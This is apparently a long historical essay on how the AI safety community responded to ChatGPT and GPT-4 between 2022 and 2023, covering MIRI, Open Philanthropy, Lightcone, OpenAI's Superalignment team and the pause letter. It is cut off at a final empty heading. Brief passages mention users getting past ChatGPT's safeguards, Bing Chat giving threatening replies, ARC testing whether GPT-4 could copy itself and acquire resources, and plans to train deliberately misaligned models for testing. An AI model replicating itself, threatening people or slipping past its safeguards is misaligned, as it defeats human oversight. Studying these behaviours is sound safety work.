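# The AI safety community's response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a possible crunch time

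## What "crunch time" means and what happened in 2022 and 2023

In debates about AI safety, "crunch time" means a concentrated period in which people make the decisions that shape the outcome of advanced AI, and others can still influence those decisions. In 2022 and 2023, new AI systems, including OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and its more capable model GPT-4, led many people who worked on AI safety to believe that such a period had begun or was close. Some worked longer hours, some changed what they worked on, and some warned the public. They still disagree about whether that was the right time to act, partly because they disagree about facts, such as how fast AI was advancing and who was ready to listen, and partly because writers have used the term for periods ranging from a few months to a century.

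### The community in 2022

AI safety is work on preventing advanced AI from causing harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. The field was small in early 2023, when 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimated that it had about 400 full-time workers.

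Some technical researchers worked on teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and others at non-profits such as Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The company teams were small too. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* puts OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven researchers in a company of around 400, and attributes this to a shortage of good researchers rather than unwillingness to hire them.

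Much of the money came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, including some to individuals who wanted to retrain. In the spring of 2022, people in the field also expected very large sums from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX went bankrupt that November, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

People argued about this on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where AI had become a main subject, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money). Most of the written record of the community's mood comes from these forums, and it is skewed because calm people had less reason to post and company staff could not write freely about what they saw at work.

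### Where the term comes from

Eli Tyre discussed the idea at length on LessWrong in 2021. He started from a claim he sometimes heard, that most alignment work will be done in the last few years before the deadline. If so, he reasoned, the main job in 2021 was to equip the people who would be working in those years. He called that last period, of a few months to a few years, "final crunch time" to distinguish it from "crunch time", which he used for the whole of this century.

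Tyre expected alignment research to change near the end. In 2021 it was largely theoretical, partly because nobody had powerful systems to experiment on. He thought that in the final period researchers would have systems designed like the dangerous ones, and capable enough that researchers could learn from their failures. So he wanted people to practise fast experimental work in advance, to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, and to be placed where companies could build their results into real products. He also expected new AI research tools to arrive monthly or faster, and thought people who could adopt them immediately would have a large advantage.

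Tyre also advised people to prepare personally, by learning the necessary fields and fixing procrastination and bad sleep beforehand. He suggested spending a week or a month each year working with no regard to cost, to find out which expensive aids are worth having, such as paying someone to stay nearby all day as a sounding board. He stressed rest, and did not recommend the longest possible hours even for crunch time itself. He wrote that ambitious people work past the point where another hour does more harm than good, and that even those who know better tend to take the least rest that keeps them functioning, though the amount that maximises output may be much larger. He wanted each person to find that amount by trial before the stakes rose.

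His readers asked who would declare crunch time and on what evidence, which he had left open. One feared that without an agreed procedure, people would spend far too much of the available time arguing about whether crunch time had started. Another recalled that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had talked about holding "fire drills", though it never held one. Staff would have spent a day or a week pretending that DeepMind had just announced a breakthrough.

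Others attached the term to an event rather than to a stretch of years. *Slowing AI* uses crunch time to mean the period shortly before companies deploy the critical models, when an extra month is supposedly worth more than a month today. In January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, rosehadshar gave a more careful definition in *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*. It starts from all the decisions that affect how transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) turns out. These decisions vary in importance and in how easily different people can influence them. Nobody can influence past decisions, and nobody knows how the remaining ones are spread over the coming years. Crunch time is a cluster of important decisions that people can still influence, though there may be no such cluster.

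The post contained no concrete examples, so a reader supplied some: releasing a particular model on a particular day, choosing what to reward a model for in training, writing a law, and deciding to have a long private conversation with a company's chief executive. The list is useful because it ranges from decisions engineers make alone in an afternoon to decisions legislatures make over years.

rosehadshar saw real uses for the concept. It can tell people when to stop improving their position and start acting directly, and it gives a large group something to coordinate on. Most of the post, though, is about how the word can mislead. A crunch time of a day has little in common with one of five years. The most important decisions may already be in the past, or they may come in several separate clusters, or they may lose importance by degrees as humanity loses power to AI. People in government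 and people in AI companies may meet their clusters at different times, so that it can be crunch time for policy staff in Washington and not for a given technical research programme.

It is also possible that nobody will recognise crunch time while it lasts. Someone whose probability that it has begun jumps from 5 to 65 per cent has a reason to change course, but the choice is much harder for someone whose probability hovers around 48 per cent for years. rosehadshar gave several reasons to expect the second situation, including that AI companies keep key information private. At the end of the post, rosehadshar knew of no work on what concrete signs would show that the period was starting, and told a reader that finding them was a job for a research team. People deciding in the spring of 2023 whether to change their lives therefore had no agreed test. The label did not settle on one date afterwards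 either. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, an interview with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, dates from 2026.

### Sprint, pivot and public alarm

People who thought crunch time had come did three different things, which are easy to confuse if all are called "mobilization". A sprint is a temporary rise in effort above what a person or organisation can sustain. A pivot is a change in what someone works on, with or without a rise in effort. Public alarm means open warnings, such as letters, statements and protests, that aim to move governments, companies or the public. Each uses up some reserve, meaning capacity that people have kept back for a critical period, such as energy, savings, credibility or colleagues they could call on.

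A researcher at a small non-profit who concludes in March 2023 that crunch time has begun could stay on her project and work seventy hours a week. This would drain her energy, but a few months of rest would restore it if she stopped before she burned out. She could instead leave the project and retrain in AI policy at her old hours. That wouldn't drain her energy, but she would live on savings for a year and give up most of the value of what she knew. Or she could tell a newspaper that disaster may be a few years off. This would take almost no energy or money, but it would put her credibility at risk. If those years passed quietly, editors would take her next warning less seriously, and rest would not restore their trust.

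So a mistake about timing does different damage in each case, and the mobilization may have come too early for one response but not for another. A pivot made three years early may even be better than one made on time, because the person has had three years to get good at the new work, but a sprint made three years early is mostly wasted. Public alarm is the hardest to judge because raising it too early also hurts other people's credibility, since a reporter who feels misled by one AI safety researcher will tend to trust the others less.

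### April 2022

The alarm began before ChatGPT. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply critical of the framing, summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. In this summary, the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival, and the way to do that is to adopt the attitude of someone trying to die with dignity.

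Log odds are the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 per cent. A person who expects to lose can therefore still make real progress, and Yudkowsky offered "dignity" as a way to keep working without believing in success. The reply objected that the phrase sounded demotivating and depressing, and so was unlikely to raise the log odds at all.

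The date confused people. MIRI staff later explained that the title and one answer near the end were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though not everyone at MIRI shared it. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had given estimates of the risk ranging from 66 to 98 per cent.

The pessimism was not new either. MIRI recounted in its 2024 strategy update that its head, Nate Soares, had written in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky had used the same language of dignity in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. He despaired mainly about the state of alignment research, and he was more certain that the problem was hard than about when the danger would come. Readers in April 2022 confused this with the separate claim that crunch time had begun, because the news arrived in the same fortnight.

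Within a short period in 2022, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and new work on robots used language models to plan. Within days, a LessWrong user posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), which put the chance that the world was already "in the crunch-time section of a short-timelines world" at above 30 per cent. (Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.) The user expected extremely dangerous systems in three to seven years (2025 to 2029) and wanted effective altruists to switch together to campaigning among AI experts for limits on computing power. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the post the same month in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022).

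The replies anticipated most of the later debate. One reader, in frequent contact with the movement's leaders, objected that the post contained no plan and feared that a campaign would "spend our chips" and achieve nothing. Another expected governments to respond to a successful alarm with hasty rules, such as badly aimed bans, meant mainly to show that they were doing something. The user had claimed that nobody would lose credibility by warning too soon, since the effects of AI would be obvious within three years. A third reader answered that large social effects are not the same as a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that false alarms always do some harm. Someone else noticed that the forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, had hardly moved.

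There was also still no one designated to raise the alarm, a gap that Tyre's readers had noticed a year earlier. The user suggested Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, but a commenter pointed out that Karnofsky's wife was the president of Anthropic.

On 10 April the user retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived". The user withdrew the call for a fire alarm and conceded that AI built in this way might not improve itself at explosive speed, but stood by the probabilities. The post is therefore poor evidence that the short timelines of April 2022 were a passing panic, and better evidence that someone can hold such timelines and still decide that public alarm is the wrong response.

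Ruby, who helped run LessWrong, gives the best account of the general mood. His *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), written within two weeks of these events, describes calls to pull fire alarms, people deciding to enter the field, and a marked rise in AI posts on the site. In the terms used above, these are demands for alarm and the beginnings of some pivots. He gave no sign that people were working themselves to exhaustion, though that would show up elsewhere before it appeared in a forum post.

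Ruby advised against haste. He pointed out that even the people with the shortest timelines measured them in years, not weeks, so there was time to think. He also argued that a bold plan that was a good idea now had probably been a good idea before. Political action worried him most, because it is irreversible and changes the situation for everyone else. He cited the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take the same irreversible step and the one who judges it most favourably takes it, even if the others have good reasons to hold off.

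In the comments, one layman complained that people on the forum seemed to be telling him he would die, and that he ought to quit his job, borrow money and rush through an advanced degree in machine learning, when he had no means of judging whether any of it was true. Others replied that he needed neither the degree nor the loans, since funders would pay for retraining. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was unusually pessimistic even among people who worried about AI, and attributed the darkening mood mostly to his influence on the site and partly to "internet cabin fever". Nobody counted how many people changed their plans that month.

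By July, Anna Salamon, who had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, was publicly asking how much a person should change in response to such an emergency. The mood lasted for some people. Ruby's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) dates the change to April 2022 and names the dignity post, PaLM and DALL-E 2 as its causes. Ruby stood by his old advice but no longer found it a complete answer.

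### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

Almost eight months passed between the retracted alarm and the product that most outsiders remember as the start.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public. Users find ways around its safeguards on the first day. |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat, a chatbot connected to its search engine. Reporters publish hostile and threatening replies, and Microsoft limits conversations to five turns. |
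| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. On the same day Anthropic releases its model Claude, and Google opens PaLM to outside developers. |
| March to May 2023 | Researchers and public figures issue a series of warnings, beginning with the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The British government hosts the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. |

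ChatGPT was a smaller technical advance than its reception suggests. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could already do most of what ChatGPT could, and people who followed the field knew that. Several of them still wrote that they had only felt the progress once they had used the chatbot themselves, and some shortened their timelines. This may have been an overdue correction or an overreaction to a good interface, and the sequence of events alone is consistent with both.

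The changes in companies' behaviour are easier to identify. Google, which saw a threat to its search business, said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI systems. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google invested $300 million in Anthropic. By rosehadshar's definition, these changes matter more than any model's test scores because they affect which decisions people could still influence. They seem to have made some decisions harder to influence and opened others to influence. Companies in open competition had less room to delay a release at a safety researcher's request. Meanwhile, legislators, journalists and voters, who had made almost no decisions about AI in April 2022, had begun to make some.

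This wider audience distinguishes 2023 from the year before. The alarm of April 2022 was largely an argument among readers of the same two forums about research that few others had noticed. In November 2023, ministers from the United States and China attended the summit at Bletchley, and their governments, the European Union and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

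## How organisations and researchers changed their work

Organisations left a better record than individuals of what they did in 2022 and 2023, because they announced their changes and usually gave reasons. Nearly all of these changes were pivots. OpenAI set up one programme with a deadline. One start-up wrote that many of its staff had never worked so hard, but this was a week before ChatGPT came out.

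People tend to explain a decision in terms their readers will accept, so their stated reasons may not be what caused it. Dates are more reliable evidence. ChatGPT can't have caused a decision made before 30 November 2022, and GPT-4 can't have caused one made before 14 March 2023 unless the people involved had seen it early. The failure of FTX, which removed a large source of money and a good deal of trust, could also explain any change that winter.

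| Who | What changed | Earliest sign of the change | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Leaves grantmaking for work on AI safety standards | Early 2022 or before | 23 February 2023 |
| Conjecture | Adds products and coordination to its research | By November 2022 | 23 November 2022 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Tests AI companies' models for dangerous abilities | 2022 | 14 March 2023 |
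| Lightcone | Closes its shared offices | Doubts in October 2022 | March 2023 |
| MIRI | Puts policy and communications ahead of research | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OpenAI | Starts the Superalignment team | July 2023 | 5 July 2023 |

### Karnofsky's leave from Open Philanthropy

The best-known person to change jobs was Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. On 23 February, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would go on leave from 8 March, for about three months and possibly longer, to work directly on AI safety. He wanted to begin with safety standards, meaning written expectations that AI companies will not build or release systems that pose too much risk, with systematic tests to check. Companies would hold themselves to the standards at first, and governments might enforce them later.

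Karnofsky thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He put the chance at no more than 50 per cent, which was still too high for his comfort, and he suspected he could help more by working on the problem than by making grants. He had also long wanted to help build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely. He and his colleagues had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him. They had promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive in 2021 and had been preparing this step for more than a year before Karnofsky announced it.

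So the preparations had begun by February 2022, before ChatGPT and before the news that made LessWrong users more pessimistic that April. ChatGPT may still have affected what he did with the leave. He wrote that some AI companies were interested in regulating themselves through safety standards, and the sudden public attention may have increased that interest, though he did not say so himself.

A reader asked Karnofsky whether he was switching from a marathon to a sprint. He replied on 21 March, a week after GPT-4's release, that he was not. He did not expect his hours to go up, and he generally worked less than he had a few years earlier because he had become a father. He wrote that his reasons for the move included timelines, the opportunities he saw and the stage Open Philanthropy had reached.

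Other readers argued about whether the pivot was wise. One had expected Karnofsky to do far more for AI safety in charge of a large budget than through direct work. Someone answered that getting companies to agree on standards is a kind of leadership, and another pointed out that he had already spent much of the previous year or two writing a blog. His marriage was more awkward, because any such standards would bind Anthropic, where his wife was president, and she owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky promised to be open about this and said he might limit himself to advice, or decide he couldn't work on standards at all.

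The leave became permanent in July, when Karnofsky (2023), in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, announced that he would stay on as director of AI strategy and work only on AI. In April 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, reported that Karnofsky planned to study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe and how to catch early signs of them. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic to work on its safety framework, the published commitments on what protections it will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. He had focused on AI since March 2023, across all three employers, with no reported increase in his hours.

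### ARC's tests of GPT-4

The kind of standards Karnofsky wanted require tests, and a team at ARC led by Beth Barnes was already developing some. This was a change of direction for ARC, which had begun as a theoretical research group. The team later became METR, an independent non-profit that counts 2023 as its first full year of operation, so the work began in 2022.

OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and never had access to the final version. That version could handle longer texts and had other improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' limits, so the team's results apply only loosely to the product released to the public.

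At an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, Barnes (2023) argued in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that such tests were a promising way to reduce existential risk and were already getting some traction. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with Asterisk, she described how her team was thinking about a danger threshold. The team was not worried about models smaller than GPT-4, but she thought evaluators should check closely whether a significantly more capable model could plausibly replicate on its own if no human resisted. Her team was still working out how a company would turn such a finding into a decision not to release the model.

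This work used GPT-4 as a subject and a standard of comparison, but it began before the model's release in March 2023. The team had access to GPT-4 before the public did, so it is one of the few groups whose behaviour the model could have influenced before the spring of 2023.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the funds associated with him had funded much of the same work as Open Philanthropy. When the exchange failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in what it called its longtermist areas (AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism) until about the end of December. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how the organisation had decided what it could still afford.

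Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, together with some that FTX's funders had made, and set a new, higher bar for funding. By value, about 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own grants would have cleared the bar outright and another 30 per cent under certain conditions. Karnofsky's single best guess for the share that would have cleared it was 55 per cent. The reasons he gave for raising the bar, which did not include ChatGPT, were the loss of other funding, a fall in the stock market (particularly in the shares of Meta, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money) and the growing number of projects seeking grants.

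In the same exercise, Open Philanthropy's staff looked for a sensible budget by calculating how much they could spend each year if their longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a real return of 5 per cent a year, spending about 8 per cent of the starting capital annually would exhaust it in 20 years, and about 5.5 per cent would exhaust it in 50. They chose a level of spending that could roughly double before it would exhaust the capital within 20 years. Karnofsky called the exercise messy and expected to revise it, and he wanted to leave room for good new projects. Still, a funder who believed that the decisive few years had begun would have planned to spend much faster. He published these figures on 30 January 2023, ten days after telling his staff about his leave.

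The loss of FTX also gave the remaining funders a reason to give more. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away, wrote in February 2023 that work on existential risk was underfunded, partly because FTX's fund had disappeared and partly because his own timelines had shortened over about five years. He expected spending on existential risk to rise. Berger later reported that Open Philanthropy had nearly doubled its annual giving in two years, to more than $750 million, and more than doubled its staff to about 110. Those figures cover all its causes, including global health, so they do not measure how much of the growth went to AI.

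People who wanted to change careers because of ChatGPT looked for grants just after the largest funder became more selective. FTX's collapse explains that winter's cuts and delays well, but it is a poor explanation for people moving towards AI work, unless they moved because the loss of funding had eliminated their jobs elsewhere.

### Lightcone closes its offices

The two explanations are hardest to separate for the closure of the Lightcone offices. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened the offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. Its head, Oliver Habryka, and his colleague Ben Pace told users on 26 January 2023 that the offices would close after 24 March, and later published their messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

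Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and people who came to parties. More than a hundred had roughly permanent access. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. Including about $75,000 a year in staff time, the offices cost about $1.4 million a year. Lightcone had paid roughly one and a half times as much rent as it needed to, because it wanted to open quickly and be able to move at short notice.

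Habryka had built the offices on the assumption that effective altruists and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so almost any help to them was worthwhile. Two months after FTX failed, he said he was closing the offices because he no longer trusted these groups enough to believe this, and because he thought it quite possible that making the field bigger did harm. He did not give a shortage of money as the reason, although the offices were expensive.

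Habryka had written down most of these doubts in October 2022, before FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release. He thought that people worried about AI had done much to advance it, and that talking about its dangers had made others more eager to build it. Much alignment research looked to him suspiciously like research on making AI more capable. He also thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made unsafe systems look safe and would lead to products that drew more money into AI.

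The FTX fraud made all of this worse. Habryka saw similar habits in the wider movement, including carelessness about honesty, so he did not regard the fraud as a freak event. ChatGPT probably had some influence too, although he did not name it as a reason. In January he guessed that RLHF, the method OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT, had removed an obstacle to selling AI, caused a huge rise in investment and perhaps set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google. But in October he had already expected something like this, so the chatbot's success mostly confirmed his fear.

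Pace's reasons were partly practical. Running two sites split the staff's attention, and maintaining an office was an ongoing commitment to its users that left little room for experiments. He had also hoped that members would invest in one another's work, but most had not. Many of the newcomers seemed to him to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people.

When Lightcone closed its offices, it turned away from growing the field and became less active. Its staff wanted time to reconsider what they were doing, in the same weeks that other people were shortening their timelines. They still saw some use in shared buildings, and went on to run Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mostly hosts programmes and events and charges for them. When a reader asked how this differed from the offices the team had come to regret, a team member answered that Lighthaven had only 10 to 20 permanent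 residents, and that the team felt good about supporting every one of them.

### MIRI turns from research to the public

There is a stronger case that ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused at least half of MIRI's change of strategy. In its January 2024 update, MIRI reported that during 2023 it had begun to prioritise policy and communications over alignment research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

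MIRI had given up on its main research push in 2020, and its leaders spent the next two years looking for a better plan. They still had more hope for a technical solution than for a treaty, because it looked so hard to reach and enforce one.

Two things changed minds at MIRI in 2023. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that companies could build a world-destroying system with few new ideas. Politicians and ordinary readers also took arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom while senators and their staff took notes.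 Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

The public's new receptiveness explains MIRI's change in work better than the improvement in AI models does. MIRI already had short timelines, so better models only slightly reinforced its existing view, whereas a receptive public gave it something new to do. MIRI did not cite FTX as a reason, and a loss of funding would not explain why it thought governments had started to listen.

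MIRI took its time changing its work. In the autumn of 2023, it polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can). The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, raised by one outlier of 52 years. MIRI hired a communications team and added a group for technical research on governance, which took up much of 2024, when outsiders saw less of MIRI than they had in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was its first since July 2022. In its communications strategy, MIRI said bluntly that its new aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

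Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, recorded her disagreement in the update. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI had more to offer through research in the longer run. She wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. She expected these to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

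One reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, and thought this was far too few to justify despair. The reader also noted that breakthroughs in physics had often come suddenly after long confusion. Another thought that if researchers made real or apparent progress on alignment in the next few years, an organisation known for calling the problem nearly hopeless would lose its credibility and could not easily change its message. MIRI had taken on this risk, as anyone who raises a public alarm does.

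### Superalignment, a programme with a deadline

OpenAI had more computing power than any of these non-profits, and in July 2023 it promised a large share of it to safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they would lead a new team to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They thought such AI could arrive within the decade. Methods like RLHF depend on people judging what a system does, and people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

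They planned to do this by building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then running it on a very large scale. To train it on tasks that people find hard to assess, they would have other AI systems help the human judges, and they would study how models apply their training to tasks that nobody can check. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and test their methods by deliberately training some misaligned models to see whether the methods caught them. To succeed, they would also have to convince other experts in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved.

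OpenAI's alignment initiative had a deadline, as a sprint would, but the announcement did not mention longer hours, and much of the team was not new. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported Leike's statement that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined. That team had already planned to train AI systems to do alignment research. Sutskever's own move to alignment was a clearer pivot, and OpenAI asked machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to make a similar switch. Otherwise, the date and the computing power were what was new.

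OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The amount was fixed by what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. If OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold by 2027, the pledge would cover only 2 per cent of it. The wording left open how the company would spread the promised compute over the four years, and whether work by other teams on the same problem would count.

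The team lasted just over ten months. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (*Fortune*) that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its share of the company's quarterly budget was never close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of them recalled that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

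These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Leike supported part of their account when he posted after resigning that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, but he did not confirm the percentages in his posts. Because the pledge was vague, ten months of low allocations did not strictly break it. However, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have meant to deliver most of the computing power later when it broke up the team it was mainly relying on to use it.

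The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five told Kahn that it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one.

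After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe. OpenAI had therefore largely reversed its pivot less than a year into the original four.

OpenAI announced Superalignment months after releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they could have prompted it, but Sutskever and Leike did not present it as a response to either. They mentioned ChatGPT only as an example of a current product whose safety other people in the company handled. ChatGPT's influence may have been indirect. Its success helped attract investment that paid for computing power, but also gave OpenAI a business that needed the same chips. FTX is an unlikely cause because OpenAI was paying for the programme itself.

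### Who worked longer hours

There are few first-hand accounts of longer hours. Karnofsky denied working more, and MIRI, Lightcone and OpenAI announced changes in priorities without mentioning hours. This is only weak evidence that their staff worked normal hours, since people who work late rarely say so publicly and organisations have little reason to advertise it. Former OpenAI staff also had a financial reason to keep quiet, as Kahn reported that the company had made them sign agreements allowing it to take back their shares if they criticised it publicly. Altman said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

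The account closest to describing a sprint comes from Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London that began in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. In a review of its first eight months, published on 23 November, Conjecture (2022) wrote that many of its staff had worked harder than ever before. It attributed this partly to its belief that it had to move much faster than ordinary science to solve alignment before powerful AI arrived. But almost any new company would be expected to work this hard in its first year, and all of this happened before ChatGPT was released.

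Conjecture's other changes of direction also came before ChatGPT. It started a product team under a separate brand, Lemma Labs, because it doubted that the usual alignment funders could pay for its plans. Conjecture had named Bankman-Fried among its investors when it launched, and twelve days after FTX's bankruptcy it described alignment funding as heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events". The bankruptcy presumably made the shortage worse. Conjecture had at first dismissed coordination as impractical, but it began to work on it with other alignment groups after finding them more willing than it expected.

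Conjecture was unusually frank in judging that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its researchers had spent too long polishing a paper on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), and the result had almost no practical use yet. A widely read theoretical post had taken months but had not helped the more experienced researchers. An incubator for independent researchers had not produced the radically different research plans it was meant to. The staff had also lost months making their work look good to funders.

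They noticed that exhaustion had made this harder to see, because people who have given everything tend to count effort as progress. They responded by shortening their experiments and publishing rougher work sooner. They thought this was already helping because the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. Their main lesson from the eight months was that they had to "optimize even harder", and they did not plan to work less.

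## The public warnings of spring 2023

Until 2023, most people who worked on AI safety shared their fears only within the field. Some had strategic reasons, such as Habryka's fear that warnings made others keener to build the technology, or the worry that a campaign would waste the community's credibility. Yudkowsky expected little from governments. In the comments under his dignity post, he told people who hoped for a political solution to try banning gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous) first, because that would be much easier. Embarrassment also played a part. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, later recalled a lot of "pent up anxiety" among people who feared being called Luddites and scaremongers.

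Between 22 March and 30 May 2023, members of the AI safety community and famous scientists outside it published an open letter, an article demanding a worldwide ban and a statement about extinction. A few others began street protests. Yudkowsky had started in February, when he appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He told TIME (2023) that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he "doubled down".

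### The pause letter

The most widely reported warning was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. It called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and joined by every key developer. If the companies did not agree to this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

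During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit them. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue. The institute also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large computing clusters, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

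The Future of Life Institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in its open letter. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested that the pause could apply to training runs that used more than a set amount of computation. It also conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months.

OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. In the letter, the institute answered, "That point is now." By rosehadshar's definition, the institute was claiming that crunch time had begun, since it thought that the decisions about the next training runs were important and that outsiders could still influence them.

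Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories knew nothing about it until the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4, and became public on 29 March. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives the same date, 29 March, for Bengio's signature.

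*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. The letter was published on 29 March, only fifteen days after GPT-4's release, so the institute must have started almost as soon as the model came out, or before. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people added false names to the list of signatories. The institute said that it had improved its checks and that all the names at the top were now genuine.

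Counts of the signatures vary widely. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Struckman and Kupiec, writing less than two months later, put the number above 50,000. In September, however, the institute reported "more than 30,000", and on 3 August 2026 its website showed 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec's figure may include names the institute had not yet verified. Anyone could sign online, so the total is a better measure of the letter's reach than of expert opinion. Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Russell.

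### Why people signed it

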